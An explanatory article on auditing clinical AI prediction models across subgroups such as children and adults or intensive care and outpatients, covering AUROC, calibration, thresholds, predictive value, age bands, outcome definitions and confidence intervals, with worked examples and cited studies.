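# Subgroup audits of clinical AI models: children and adults, intensive care and outpatients

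## What a subgroup audit measures

A clinical AI model takes patient data, such as laboratory values, a heart tracing or an X-ray, and returns a score for how likely the patient is to have some condition. Developers usually report how well the score works across all test patients combined. A subgroup audit repeats the measurement in each subgroup, such as children and adults, or intensive care patients and outpatients. The difference in a measure between two subgroups is called a gap.

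Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Development and temporal validation of a calibrated machine learning model*, tested a model that predicts which hospital patients will have a positive blood culture (microbes growing in a blood sample). They measured how well it ranked patients using AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The AUROC was 0.80 over all 11,898 hospital stays, 0.68 among adults alone and 0.66 among children alone.

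### The measures, on ten patients

An example with ten invented patients shows how a pooled figure can be better than the figure for either group. The score is a predicted risk between 0 and 1, and the model raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold of 0.45.

| Patient | Group | Predicted risk | Has the condition | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | adult | 0.80 | yes | yes |
| B | adult | 0.70 | no | yes |
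| C | adult | 0.60 | yes | yes |
| D | adult | 0.50 | yes | yes |
| E | adult | 0.40 | no | no |
| F | child | 0.35 | no | no |
| G | child | 0.30 | no | no |
| H | child | 0.20 | yes | no |
| I | child | 0.10 | no | no |
| J | child | 0.05 | no | no |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition (here four in ten). Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who get an alert (three of four), and specificity is the share of patients without it who get none (five of six). Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct (three of four). *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that sensitivity and specificity are conditional on the patient's true state, which nobody knows when the model runs. Positive predictive value is conditional on the alert, which the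 doctor can see.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against one minus specificity at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it, so it doesn't depend on choosing a threshold. For example, four patients with the condition and six without make 24 pairs. If the patient with the condition scores higher in 18 of them, the AUROC is 18/24, or 0.75.

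Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The loosest form requires only that the average predicted risk equal the prevalence, and in the table both are 0.40. A stricter form requires, for example, that about 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the condition. Checking this takes a plot of observed against predicted risk and far more than ten patients.

| Measure | All ten | Adults | Children |
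|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 4/10 | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| AUROC | 18/24 = 0.75 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Sensitivity | 3/4 | 3/3 | 0/1 |
| Specificity | 5/6 | 1/2 | 4/4 |
| Positive predictive value | 3/4 | 3/4 | no alerts |
| Average predicted risk | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The model misses the only sick child and ranks the children no better than chance, although its average predicted risk is exactly right in both groups. The pooled AUROC looks better because 14 of the 24 pairs match an adult with a child. The model gets 12 of those 14 right just by giving adults higher scores, because adults in this table are more often sick.

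The blood-culture model has the same weakness on real patients. Cultures came back positive in 14.3% of the adults' stays and 2.0% of the children's. Based on the published counts, about 56% of all pairs of a positive and a negative patient consist of an adult and a child, and the model must have ordered roughly 90% of those correctly to reach its overall AUROC. Huang and colleagues also tried a model whose only input was whether the patient was an adult, and its AUROC was 0.72. Telling adults from children does not help a doctor on a children's ward, where every patient is a child.

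Pooling can also make a model look worse than it is. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) contains a constructed score equal to four times the patient's group number, plus one if the patient has the condition. The score ranks patients perfectly within each group, but across groups it reflects little except group membership. With two groups of equal size and a prevalence of one half in each, the pooled AUROC is therefore 0.75, and with ten such groups it falls to 0.55.

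### Equal AUROC, unequal errors

A model may be much less safe for children than for adults even if an audit finds the same AUROC in both groups. Clinicians treat patients according to the model's alerts, which depend on a threshold that AUROC does not take into account.

Suppose the scores of adults without the condition follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and the scores of adults with the condition follow N(2,1). A threshold of 1 is one standard deviation above the first mean and one below the second, so 84% of adults without the condition score below it and 84% of adults with the condition score above it. Specificity and sensitivity are therefore both 84%. The AUROC is the probability that a random adult with the condition scores higher than a random adult without it. The difference between their scores has mean 2 and standard deviation √2,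 so the AUROC is Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Adding 1 to every child's score, sick or well, gives healthy children the distribution N(1,1) and sick children N(3,1). The added 1 cancels in every comparison between two children, so the AUROC among children is still 0.92. But the threshold now equals the average healthy child's score, so specificity drops to 50%, while sensitivity rises to 98%. Of every 100 healthy children, 50 set off a false alert, compared with 16 of every 100 healthy adults.

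Subtracting 1 instead reverses the errors, so specificity among children is 98% but the model misses half of the sick children. The AUROC is still 0.92. In both cases, moving the children's threshold by the same amount as their scores restores both sensitivity and specificity to 84% without retraining. A low AUROC among children would be harder to fix, because changing the threshold does not improve how the model ranks patients.

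Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models for this pattern, using one threshold per model for everyone. No model had a statistically significant difference in AUROC between race groups within either of the two hospitals that recorded race. False positive rates (one minus specificity) differed significantly in 107 of the 117 models at one hospital and in 54 at the other. In the median model, the worst-off group had 12 more false alerts per 100 X-rays without the finding at the first hospital and 6 more at the second.

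The null result for AUROC is weaker than it sounds, because in a typical model the test could detect only differences of roughly 0.07 to 0.08 or more. The pattern does not hold for age. Lotfinia and colleagues compared age bands within hospitals and found significant AUROC differences in 64 of the 117 models. Their youngest band was everyone under 40, so the study provides little evidence about children.

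The AUROC also doesn't detect poor calibration. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would not change the AUROC, even though a woman almost certain to have cancer would then get a predicted risk below 1%. In Huang and colleagues' model, the average predicted risk before correction was 37%, while 7.5% of stays had a positive culture. Rescaling the risks lowered the average to 7.4% and did not change the AUROC.

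A shared threshold can produce unequal errors between groups even when the predicted risks are well calibrated. After the correction, the blood-culture model predicted an average risk of 13.8% for adults and 2.3% for children, close to the true rates in both groups. The lowest threshold at which Huang and colleagues measured sensitivity and specificity was 5%, more than twice the average predicted risk for children and well under half the average for adults. Sensitivity at that threshold was 88% across all patients and is probably lower among children.

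Which error matters more depends on the decision that follows the alert. Van Calster and colleagues examine a model for ovarian tumors, where a common threshold is a 10% risk of cancer. Choosing 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each cancer properly treated. Among 894 women, the model at that threshold missed 20 of 434 cancers and flagged 164 of 460 benign tumors. A developer who sets one threshold for children and adults assumes that missed cases and false alarms have the same relative importance in both groups.

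### What an alert is worth in different care settings

Positive predictive value can differ sharply between two care settings even when sensitivity and specificity do not. Suppose the test from the adult example, which has 84% sensitivity and 84% specificity, is used on 1,000 patients in an intensive care unit (ICU), where 34% have the condition, and on 1,000 patients in a clinic, where 5% do.

| Per 1,000 patients | ICU, prevalence 34% | Clinic, prevalence 5% |
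|---|---|---|
| With the condition | 340 | 50 |
| Correct alerts | 286 | 42 |
| Without the condition | 660 | 950 |
| False alerts | 106 | 152 |
| Positive predictive value | 286/392 = 73% | 42/194 = 22% |
| Cases among patients with no alert | 54/608 = 9% | 8/806 = 1% |

Nearly three in four alerts are correct in the ICU, compared with about one in five in the clinic. But a patient without an alert is much less likely to be a missed case in the clinic than in the ICU.

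Both prevalences are realistic for a weakly pumping heart, one whose main chamber expels 40% or less of its blood with each beat. Jentzer, Kashou and colleagues (2021), in *Left ventricular systolic dysfunction identification using artificial intelligence-augmented electrocardiogram*, found the condition in 34% of 5,680 cardiac ICU patients. Carter, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, tested software that detects it from an electrocardiogram, the standard heart tracing, in 13,960 adults in routine care at four American sites. Prevalence was 7.9% overall and 5.6% at the site where it was lowest. The software's results were close to those of the invented test: AUROC 0.92, sensitivity 84.5%, specificity 83.6%, and positive predictive value 30.5%.

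The share of alerts that are correct would be even lower when screening people without symptoms. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease*, a review, reports that 1.4% to 4% of the population has weakness of this chamber without symptoms. At that prevalence, with 84% sensitivity and specificity, between 7% and 18% of alerts would be correct.

In practice, sensitivity and specificity usually change with the setting. In the cardiac ICU, Jentzer and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.83 for an electrocardiogram model of the same family, with 73% sensitivity and 78% specificity. At 34% prevalence, that gives a positive predictive value of about 63%, ten points lower than in the table. An audit therefore needs all of these figures for each setting, each with a confidence interval, because small groups can show gaps by chance.

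### Why precision-recall areas do not compare

Many papers also report the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is another name for positive predictive value and recall another name for sensitivity, and the curve plots one against the other over all thresholds. Because precision depends on prevalence, so does the area. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write the two areas side by side. With t the score of a randomly chosen patient who has the condition, FPR(t) the share of patients without it who score above t, and π the prevalence:

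AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

Precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) · E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

Here E is the average over patients with the condition. Prevalence is not in the first line, but it enters the second directly as π and indirectly through P(score > t), the share of all patients who score above t.

A model that guesses at random gets an area under the precision-recall curve equal to the prevalence, π. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012) proved in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* that even the worst possible ranking has an area of at least 1 + (1 − π) ln(1 − π)/π, which is about 0.005 at 1% prevalence and 0.31 at 50%.

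For the blood-culture model, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.293 among adults and 0.061 among children. The adult figure is almost five times the children's, although the two AUROCs differ by less than 0.02. Random guessing would give 0.143 for adults and 0.020 for children, so the children's figure is the larger multiple of its own baseline. Boyd and colleagues suggest subtracting the lowest achievable area and rescaling, which they say reduces the effect of prevalence without removing it. Here that gives about 0.24 for adults and 0.05 for children, so most of the spurious difference remains.

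This dependence on prevalence also matters when developers use the area under the precision-recall curve to choose between models. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%. Choosing by this area improved the model mostly for the 5% group, and in the more realistic version the ranking within the 1% group got worse. On four public datasets, the effect was clear only where the groups' prevalences differed widely.

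### How the groups differ

Children, usually defined in medical data as everyone under 18, are hard for a model to assess because their normal values change as they grow. *Pediatric Vital Sign Distribution Derived From a Multi-Centered Emergency Department Database* (Sepanski, Godambe and Zaritsky, 2018) charts heart rates from 1.2 million emergency visits. The median was 153 beats per minute in the first month of life and 84 at age 17. A rate of 121 is at the fifth percentile for a newborn but above the ninety-fifth for a 17-year-old, so a model trained on adults would classify a slow newborn heart rate as fast.

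Images change with age too. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, a scoping review, reports that young children have more barrel-shaped chests and smaller lung volumes, that they move and breathe during the exposure, and that an infant's heart takes up more of the image. Growing vertebrae are normally somewhat wedge-shaped, which software can mistake for a fracture. In *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, models trained on adult X-rays to detect an enlarged heart gave more false positives in healthy children the younger they were. An upward shift in scores would produce this pattern.

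Intensive care patients and outpatients differ in how common disease is. In the hospital data behind *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, 54.3% of inpatients and ICU patients had structural heart disease, compared with 44.4% of emergency patients and 36.9% of outpatients. The groups also differ in case mix, which is the spread of severity, age, other illnesses and look-alike conditions. In intensive care, a ventilator may set the breathing rate and drugs may maintain blood pressure, so a normal reading does not mean the same thing as it would in a clinic.

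X-ray images differ between care settings. Patients too ill to stand usually have their chest X-ray taken from front to back, which magnifies the heart. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested a model for enlarged hearts on 22,281 X-rays and found an AUROC of 0.85 on front-to-back images and 0.90 on back-to-front ones. At the same threshold, sensitivity was 46% and 59% respectively, and specificity was nearly equal. Tubes, drains and other devices in the image, which are common in intensive care, can also affect such models' output.

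## How an audit is carried out

Before computing any results, an auditor states what the model is for and which patients it covers, chooses the subgroups, collects test data the model has never seen, and defines the condition. The auditor then computes the measures in each subgroup with confidence intervals, compares the groups, and reports the results. Most of these steps involve a choice, and a single choice can change an AUROC by 0.1 or more, or reverse which of two groups looks worse.

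### The intended use

A statement of intended use names the patients, the moment when the model produces its score, the person who reads the score and the action that follows. The action determines which measure matters most. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) work through three hospital models in *KAISEN*, a study of audit methods on simulated patients. Hospitals use a readmission model to choose who gets extra support after discharge, so the error to compare across groups is the share of high-risk patients it misses. For a sepsis alert (sepsis is life-threatening organ failure from the body's response to infection), they would compare missed cases at a fixed rate of alarms. Doctors read a score for the risk of dying in hospital as a number, for instance when they discuss treatment goals with a family, so calibration matters most for that model.

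The intended use also determines which patients belong in the test data. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* included only patients whose doctors had already ordered a heart ultrasound. Its outpatient results therefore come from people whose doctors had a reason to check their hearts, and the model could perform differently when screening everyone who visits a clinic.

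### Age bands

Auditors fix the subgroups before they see any results, because anyone who tries enough age cut-offs will find a gap by chance. In *Patient-level validation of a foundation-model pipeline for pediatric lung sounds*, Akbasli and Serin (2026) also decided in advance to call the prediction of a child's disease group "not demonstrated" unless the model beat both a version that used only age and sex and the rule of always guessing the most common diagnosis. The model beat the age-and-sex version but not the rule, classifying 46% of children correctly against the rule's 60%. They had settled the model's design earlier on the same database, so the plan protects only the evaluation. Some methods, such as the one Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues describe in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (2024), instead search the data for subgroups where a model performs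 poorly. An auditor should confirm those subgroups on fresh data.

The upper age limit for children varies. *Pediatric Medical Devices*, a guidance page from the US Food and Drug Administration, counts patients as pediatric until their 22nd birthday, while most hospital studies of adults start at 18, so a 19-year-old can be in either group. A higher limit adds young people with nearly adult bodies, which will usually make the pediatric group look more like the adult group.

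Sources also divide childhood into different age bands. The table compares the FDA's bands for medical devices with those in E11, a drug trial guideline that the FDA also publishes, and with the age bands for blood pressure in *International Consensus Criteria for Pediatric Sepsis and Septic Shock* (Schlapbach, Watson and colleagues, 2024).

| | FDA, devices | E11, drug trials | Sepsis criteria, blood pressure |
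|---|---|---|---|
| Newborns | first 28 days | 0 to 27 days, preterm babies separate | under 1 month |
| Infants and toddlers | 29 days to under 2 years | 28 days to 23 months | 1 to 11 months; 1 to under 2 years |
| Children | 2 to under 12 years | 2 to 11 years | 2 to under 5 years; 5 to under 12 years |
| Adolescents | 12 through 21 years | 12 to 16–18 years, by region | 12 to 17 years |

A single "pediatric" age band hides results for the youngest patients. The newborn period is only one of the 216 months before a person turns 18, so newborns barely affect the average unless the test data come from a newborn unit. Yet their normal heart rate is the furthest from an adult's. A wide band can also hide weaker results in older children. In Akbasli and Serin's study, the AUROC for abnormal lung sounds stayed between 0.93 and 0.96 in every age band, but sensitivity was 89% in children under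 three, 65% in those aged six to eleven, and 80% in all children combined.

The FDA describes any division of childhood into age bands as partly arbitrary and warns that using many bands may needlessly raise the number of patients a study needs. It suggests that researchers can sometimes treat age as continuous instead, which in an audit would mean plotting sensitivity against age.

Age since birth also puts premature babies in the wrong age band. FDA's *E11(R1) Addendum* (2018) extends the newborn period of a premature baby to 27 days after the expected date of delivery. Under this rule, a baby born 12 weeks early counts as a newborn for 111 days, but an auditor who has only the date of birth would move the baby to the infant band after four weeks.

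An audit should report patients with no recorded age as a separate group. *One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that sorts German emergency patients by urgency. The model identified 86% of the most urgent cases in the full test set, 78% among children and 67% among patients whose age was missing. An audit that dropped records without an age would leave out the lowest of these three results.

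### Care setting

Care setting can mean where the patient entered the hospital or where the patient was when the model produced its score. Someone who arrives through the emergency department and develops sepsis in the ICU a week later is an emergency patient by the first definition and an ICU patient by the second. The second definition suits an alert better because, in this case, ICU staff receive it. The choice of definition affects many patients. At the hospital studied in *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, staff started the sepsis protocol outside the emergency department in 46% of cases, mostly in the ICU.

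Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert built into hospital record software, on 198,494 adult visits. They reported results by location and by type of visit. When they grouped predictions by the patient's location at the time, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in the ICU. When they scored each visit once and grouped visits by type, it was 0.92 for emergency patients who went home and 0.75 for those who were admitted.

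A doctor in the emergency department cannot use that second pair of figures, because nobody yet knows which patients will go home. The 0.90 applies to everyone in the department, but part of it probably comes from the model separating patients who went home (0.3% had sepsis) from those who stayed (10% had sepsis). This is the pooling effect from the ten-patient example.

Many hospital databases do not mark outpatients. For the electrocardiogram study, the researchers matched the time of each heart tracing to the records of ICU stays, emergency visits and admissions. They counted a tracing with no match as outpatient, unless it was taken on the day of an urgent admission or the day before, in which case they counted it as acute. This rule classified 24% of the patients as outpatients. The researchers call it an approximation. One predictable error is that a patient whose hospital stay is missing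 from the records is counted as an outpatient, which makes the outpatient group look sicker than it is.

### Test data the model has not seen

The auditor must split the training and test data by patient. In Akbasli and Serin's study of a widely used lung-sound database, 736 children contributed a median of 18 sounds each, so a random split of the sounds would put almost every child in both sets. The model could then do well by recognizing children from its training data. Akbasli and Serin also note that the database's official test set includes sounds from children who appear in its training set.

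The data should also come from the hospital that will use the model, because performance can vary between sites. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the AUROC of the second Epic model ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across four American health systems. Dutta and colleagues trained their version on visits from early 2023 and tested it on visits from 2024. They hid the scores from clinicians, because an alert that prompts early treatment can prevent the event it predicted and then be counted as a false alarm.

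Exclusions can remove the hardest cases. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the same Epic model on 31,951 hospital visits, 1,049 of them with sepsis. The study left out 119 visits in which the first score came at the moment sepsis began, so the model gave no warning. Counting these as missed would lower sensitivity from 62% to about 56%. If such patients arrive mainly through one department, the exclusion inflates that department's measured sensitivity most.

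### The definition of the condition

Two AUROCs are comparable only if both use the same definition of the condition. Dutta and colleagues compared one set of scores with three official definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 with the definition that American hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 with Sepsis-3, the international definition for adults, and 0.85 with the definition for public health surveillance. The definition also changed which patients the model appeared to do worse on. With Sepsis-3, it did better on patients admitted directly (0.80) than on those admitted through the emergency department (0.75). With the other two definitions, it did worse on direct admissions by 0.02.

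Sepsis is deliberately defined differently for children and adults. Sepsis-3 requires a rise of at least two points on an adult scale of organ failure, and its developers used no data from children. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* call it inappropriate to apply Sepsis-3 directly to children, partly because nobody had settled which measurements indicate organ failure in a child. Schlapbach and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with the Phoenix criteria, which apply to patients under 18 except premature newborns and babies still in hospital after birth. Under these criteria, a child with a suspected infection has sepsis if problems with breathing, circulation, clotting or consciousness total at least two points.

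Those points adjust the label for what is normal at each age. An average blood pressure of 35 mm Hg scores no points in a two-week-old, one point in a three-year-old and two points in a fifteen-year-old. If the fifteen-year-old also has a suspected infection, that reading alone is enough for the sepsis label.

Even pediatric definitions of sepsis differ. The 2005 criteria counted signs of inflammation that "basically every child with a bad cold has", according to R. Scott Watson, who helped develop the 2024 Phoenix criteria, in an article by the Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM, 2024). *When Fever Hides Fire*, a review, reports a kappa of 0.16 between the two sets of criteria, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

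Suppose a hospital has 900 well patients with scores distributed as N(0,1), 50 mildly ill patients with N(1,1) and 50 severely ill patients with N(3,1). If the label covers both ill groups, the AUROC is 0.87. If it covers only the severely ill, so that mild cases count as negative, the same scores give an AUROC of 0.98. An audit that used the broad label for children and the strict one for adults would find a gap of 0.11 even if the model worked equally well for both.

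If the outcome is defined differently for children and adults, the auditor can add one that has the same meaning at every age, such as a positive blood culture or death in hospital. Otherwise, the report should give each group's AUROC beside that group's outcome definition and not subtract one AUROC from the other.

Missing or wrong records can also make labels differ between groups. The electrocardiogram researchers counted a heart valve finding as absent when nobody had filled in the field. Most records had no grade for aortic valve leakage, and the AUROC for that finding was 0.73 under this rule and 0.63 among graded records only. The researchers treat the two figures as bounds. If intensive care staff fill in such fields more often than clinic staff, the rule creates a difference in labels between the two settings. Roller and colleagues judged about 30% of their urgency labels to be wrong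 and note that staff tend to rate children as more urgent than they are. A model that correctly gives a child a lower rating then counts as having missed an urgent case.

### The unit of analysis

A hospital alert may score a patient every 15 minutes, which makes 96 scores a day. The auditor can evaluate one result per patient, one per visit or every score separately. Tuttle and colleagues compared the last two approaches on the same visits:

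| | Per visit | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as the model's answer | highest score in the 8 hours before sepsis, or in the whole stay if there was none | highest score in the past 2 hours, checked every hour |
| What counts as a case | sepsis during the visit | sepsis within the next 8 hours |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 |

The per-visit method treats patients with and without sepsis differently. It ignores false alarms more than eight hours before sepsis, and patients without sepsis had short stays (a median of 4.7 hours), which left little time for false alarms. Dutta and colleagues found a smaller drop, from 0.89 to 0.84, for a version trained on their own hospitals' data.

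Whether an audit counts results per visit or per prediction affects comparisons between care settings, because ICU patients stay longer and receive more scores. If it counts per visit, a patient without sepsis has many more chances to be counted as a false alert in the ICU than in a clinic that computes a single score, even if every score is equally reliable. If it counts per prediction, a few long stays can dominate the ICU result. An audit that compares settings should use the same unit and time window in all of them, for example one score per patient at a fixed time after arrival.

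Results also depend on how each patient's scores are combined. Akbasli and Serin's model detected 80% of abnormal lung sounds. When they averaged the scores for each child, it identified only 28% of the children with abnormal sounds, since most sounds from a sick child are normal. Counting a child as positive once the model flagged two sounds raised this to 79%, but specificity fell from 99% to 78%. They chose this rule after seeing the results, so its figures are probably a little optimistic.

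### The threshold

An audit should report errors at the threshold the hospital will use. Tuttle and colleagues used the threshold Epic recommends for a first evaluation, 25 on a scale of 0 to 100, for all ages. Sensitivity was 35% and specificity 99% in patients under 34, compared with 67% and 68% in those over 69. The model missed 35 of the 54 sepsis cases in the youngest group, although its AUROC was 0.87 there and 0.75 in the oldest group.

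The auditor then repeats the analysis with one threshold per group to see how much of a gap the hospital could remove by using separate thresholds. In Roy and colleagues' simulations, separate thresholds narrowed the gap in error rates in all 48 test runs. Recalibrating the risks within each group narrowed it in only 19, so recalibration is not a substitute. The auditor must choose the group thresholds using patients outside the test set, or the result will look too good. Separate thresholds for children and adults also mean that a patient with the same predicted risk may be treated differently after passing the age cutoff.

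### Comparing and reporting

Each measure needs a confidence interval, which the auditor can compute by resampling whole patients rather than single scores. The auditor should then compare separate groups, such as children and adults. Roller and colleagues instead compared each subgroup with the full test set, which contains that subgroup. If children account for 30% of the urgent cases, the difference in sensitivity between children and the full set is only 70% of the difference between children and everyone else.

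A report should include the groups that are too small to judge and identify them as such. Roy and colleagues point out that an audit can find no gap because none exists, because the auditor examined the wrong features, or because the groups were too small. In their simulations, the gap between age groups averaged 0.11 and was not significant for any of 16 diseases, but the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.33 or more.

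### Reading a results table

The following table is for an invented alert tool that predicts a positive blood culture within 24 hours. Each patient contributes one score, the threshold is the same for everyone, and care setting means where the patient was when scored. Calibration is the number of events observed divided by the number the tool predicted, so a value above 1 means the tool underestimates risk. The 95% confidence intervals come from a standard formula that uses the AUROC and the numbers of patients with and without the event.

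| Group | Patients | Events | Prevalence | AUROC (95% CI) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All patients** | 20,000 | 1,000 | 5.0% | 0.91 (0.90–0.92) | 81% | 84% | 1.00 |
| **Age** | | | | | | | |
| 0–27 days | 300 | 24 | 8.0% | 0.82 (0.72–0.92) | 46% | 92% | 1.85 |
| 28 days–23 months | 900 | 36 | 4.0% | 0.84 (0.76–0.92) | 69% | 81% | 1.20 |
| 2–11 years | 1,800 | 45 | 2.5% | 0.91 (0.85–0.97) | 82% | 84% | 1.00 |
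| 12–17 years | 1,000 | 35 | 3.5% | 0.91 (0.84–0.98) | 83% | 84% | 0.97 |
| All under 18 | 4,000 | 140 | 3.5% | 0.87 (0.83–0.91) | 73% | 84% | 1.13 |
| 18 and over | 16,000 | 860 | 5.4% | 0.91 (0.90–0.92) | 82% | 84% | 0.98 |
| **Care setting** | | | | | | | |
| Intensive care | 2,000 | 360 | 18.0% | 0.84 (0.81–0.87) | 86% | 62% | 1.09 |
| Ward | 6,000 | 390 | 6.5% | 0.88 (0.86–0.90) | 80% | 80% | 1.00 |
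| Emergency department | 8,000 | 224 | 2.8% | 0.90 (0.87–0.93) | 76% | 87% | 0.97 |
| Outpatient clinic | 4,000 | 26 | 0.7% | 0.92 (0.85–0.99) | 69% | 93% | 0.52 |

The events column is the place to start, because the number of events limits what can be concluded from the rest of the row. The clinic has 4,000 patients but only 26 events, so its AUROC is less certain than the ICU's, which is based on half as many patients but 360 events. The clinic's sensitivity of 69% means the model detected 18 of the 26 cases, and detecting three more would have raised it to 81%.

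The row for all patients under 18 looks only moderately worse than the adult row, but the tool missed 13 of the 24 infected newborns. The newborns' AUROC is uncertain and could be as good as the adults'. Their sensitivity is clearly lower, since even with so few cases its interval runs from about 28% to 65%, against 82% in adults. Part of the cause seems to be that the tool underestimates newborns' risk. They had nearly twice as many infections as it predicted, so their scores are too low for the shared threshold. If the scores follow normal curves, a lower threshold for newborns would bring sensitivity and specificity to about 74% each, still below the adult figures.

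Among the care settings, the tool's AUROC is highest in the clinic and lowest in the ICU. But because infections are much rarer in the clinic, only 6% of alerts there are correct, compared with 33% in the ICU. The clinic's calibration of 0.52 means the tool predicted about twice as many infections as occurred, so a clinic doctor should not read its percentages as actual risks.

The age rows and the care-setting rows should each add up to the total, as they do here. If either set adds up to less, the auditor has dropped patients whose age or location was missing. The table has no row for newborns in intensive care, so a newborn unit cannot use it to see how the tool performs on its own patients.

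## Confidence intervals and whether a gap is real

An audit tests a model on one sample of patients. Another sample from the same hospital would give a somewhat different AUROC, and could give a very different one if few of the patients are sick. The true AUROC is the one an auditor would find with unlimited patients of the same kind, and a confidence interval is the range of values for it that fit the data reasonably well.

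If many auditors each drew a fresh sample and computed a 95% confidence interval in the same way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* rejects the common reading that one published interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value, because the value is either inside that interval or not. The 95% also depends on the assumptions behind the calculation. An interval does not account for wrong labels, or for test patients who differ from those the hospital will treat. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, reports that even experienced researchers misread intervals.

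### Computing the interval

Most methods start from the standard error, which is the standard deviation an estimate would have over many repeated samples. If the estimates follow a normal curve, the 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula for the standard error (SE) of an AUROC. It needs only the AUROC itself, written A, the number of patients with the condition (events, n₁) and the number without it (non-events, n₀):

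SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A)

Q₁ is the chance that two random patients with the condition both score higher than one random patient without it. Q₂ is the chance that one random patient with the condition scores higher than both of two random patients without it. The formula includes these terms because each patient appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The expressions for Q₁ and Q₂ assume a particular distribution of scores, but Hanley and McNeil found that other distributions gave almost the same standard error.

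Suppose an audit includes 5,000 adults, 500 of them with the condition, and the AUROC among them is 0.80. Then Q₁ is 0.667, Q₂ is 0.711 and A² is 0.64, so:

SE² = [0.16 + 499 × 0.0267 + 4,499 × 0.0711] / (500 × 4,500) = 0.000148

For adults, the standard error of the AUROC is 0.0122 and the interval runs from 0.776 to 0.824. The same audit includes 400 children, 20 of them with the condition. Their AUROC is 0.74, with a standard error of 0.065 and an interval from 0.61 to 0.87. The model may rank children poorly, or it may rank them better than it ranks adults.

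The children's interval is wide because so few of them are sick. When both counts are fairly large, the formula is close to:

SE² ≈ (Q₂ − A²)/n₁ + (Q₁ − A²)/n₀

For the children, the first term is 0.0041 and the second is 0.0001, so almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 20 events. Adding 380 more healthy children would only reduce the margin on each side from 0.127 to 0.126, while 20 more sick children would reduce it to 0.091.

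An auditor can also use the formula to plan a study. Estimating an AUROC of 0.80 to within 0.03 requires about 316 events, or 3,160 patients at 10% prevalence. At 2% prevalence, roughly the rate of positive blood cultures in the children's hospital stays described earlier, it requires about 306 events, or about 15,300 stays. Halving the margin of error requires about four times as many patients.

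DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, developed a method that takes the variance from the scores themselves, with no assumption about their shape. For each sick patient, it computes the share of well patients who score lower. For each well patient, it computes the share of sick patients who score higher. Both sets of shares average to the AUROC. If S₁ and S₀ are the variances of the two sets, then:

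SE² = S₁/n₁ + S₀/n₀

In the ten-patient example, the four sick patients score higher than 6, 5, 5 and 2 of the six well patients, which gives shares of 1, 0.83, 0.83 and 0.33. These shares average 0.75, which is the AUROC, and have a variance of 0.083. The well patients' shares have a variance of 0.075, so SE² is 0.083/4 + 0.075/6 = 0.033 and the standard error is 0.18. The 95% interval would run from 0.39 to 1.11, past the maximum possible AUROC of 1, because the normal curve is a bad approximation with only four sick patients.

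The problem shrinks gradually as samples grow. Hanley and McNeil applied their formula to one reader's ratings of 109 brain scans, which had an AUROC of 0.905, and got an interval of 0.845 to 0.965. A method that allows for a skewed distribution gave 0.824 to 0.951.

In *Comparative assessment of three common algorithms for estimating the variance*, Cleves (2002) simulated tests with 10 to 150 patients in each of the sick and well groups. For continuous scores, the Hanley-McNeil and DeLong methods gave similar and accurate standard errors when each group had more than about 30 patients. In smaller samples, both tended to underestimate the uncertainty. For scores with only four to eight possible values, the Hanley-McNeil standard errors were often too large, so DeLong's method suits such scores better.

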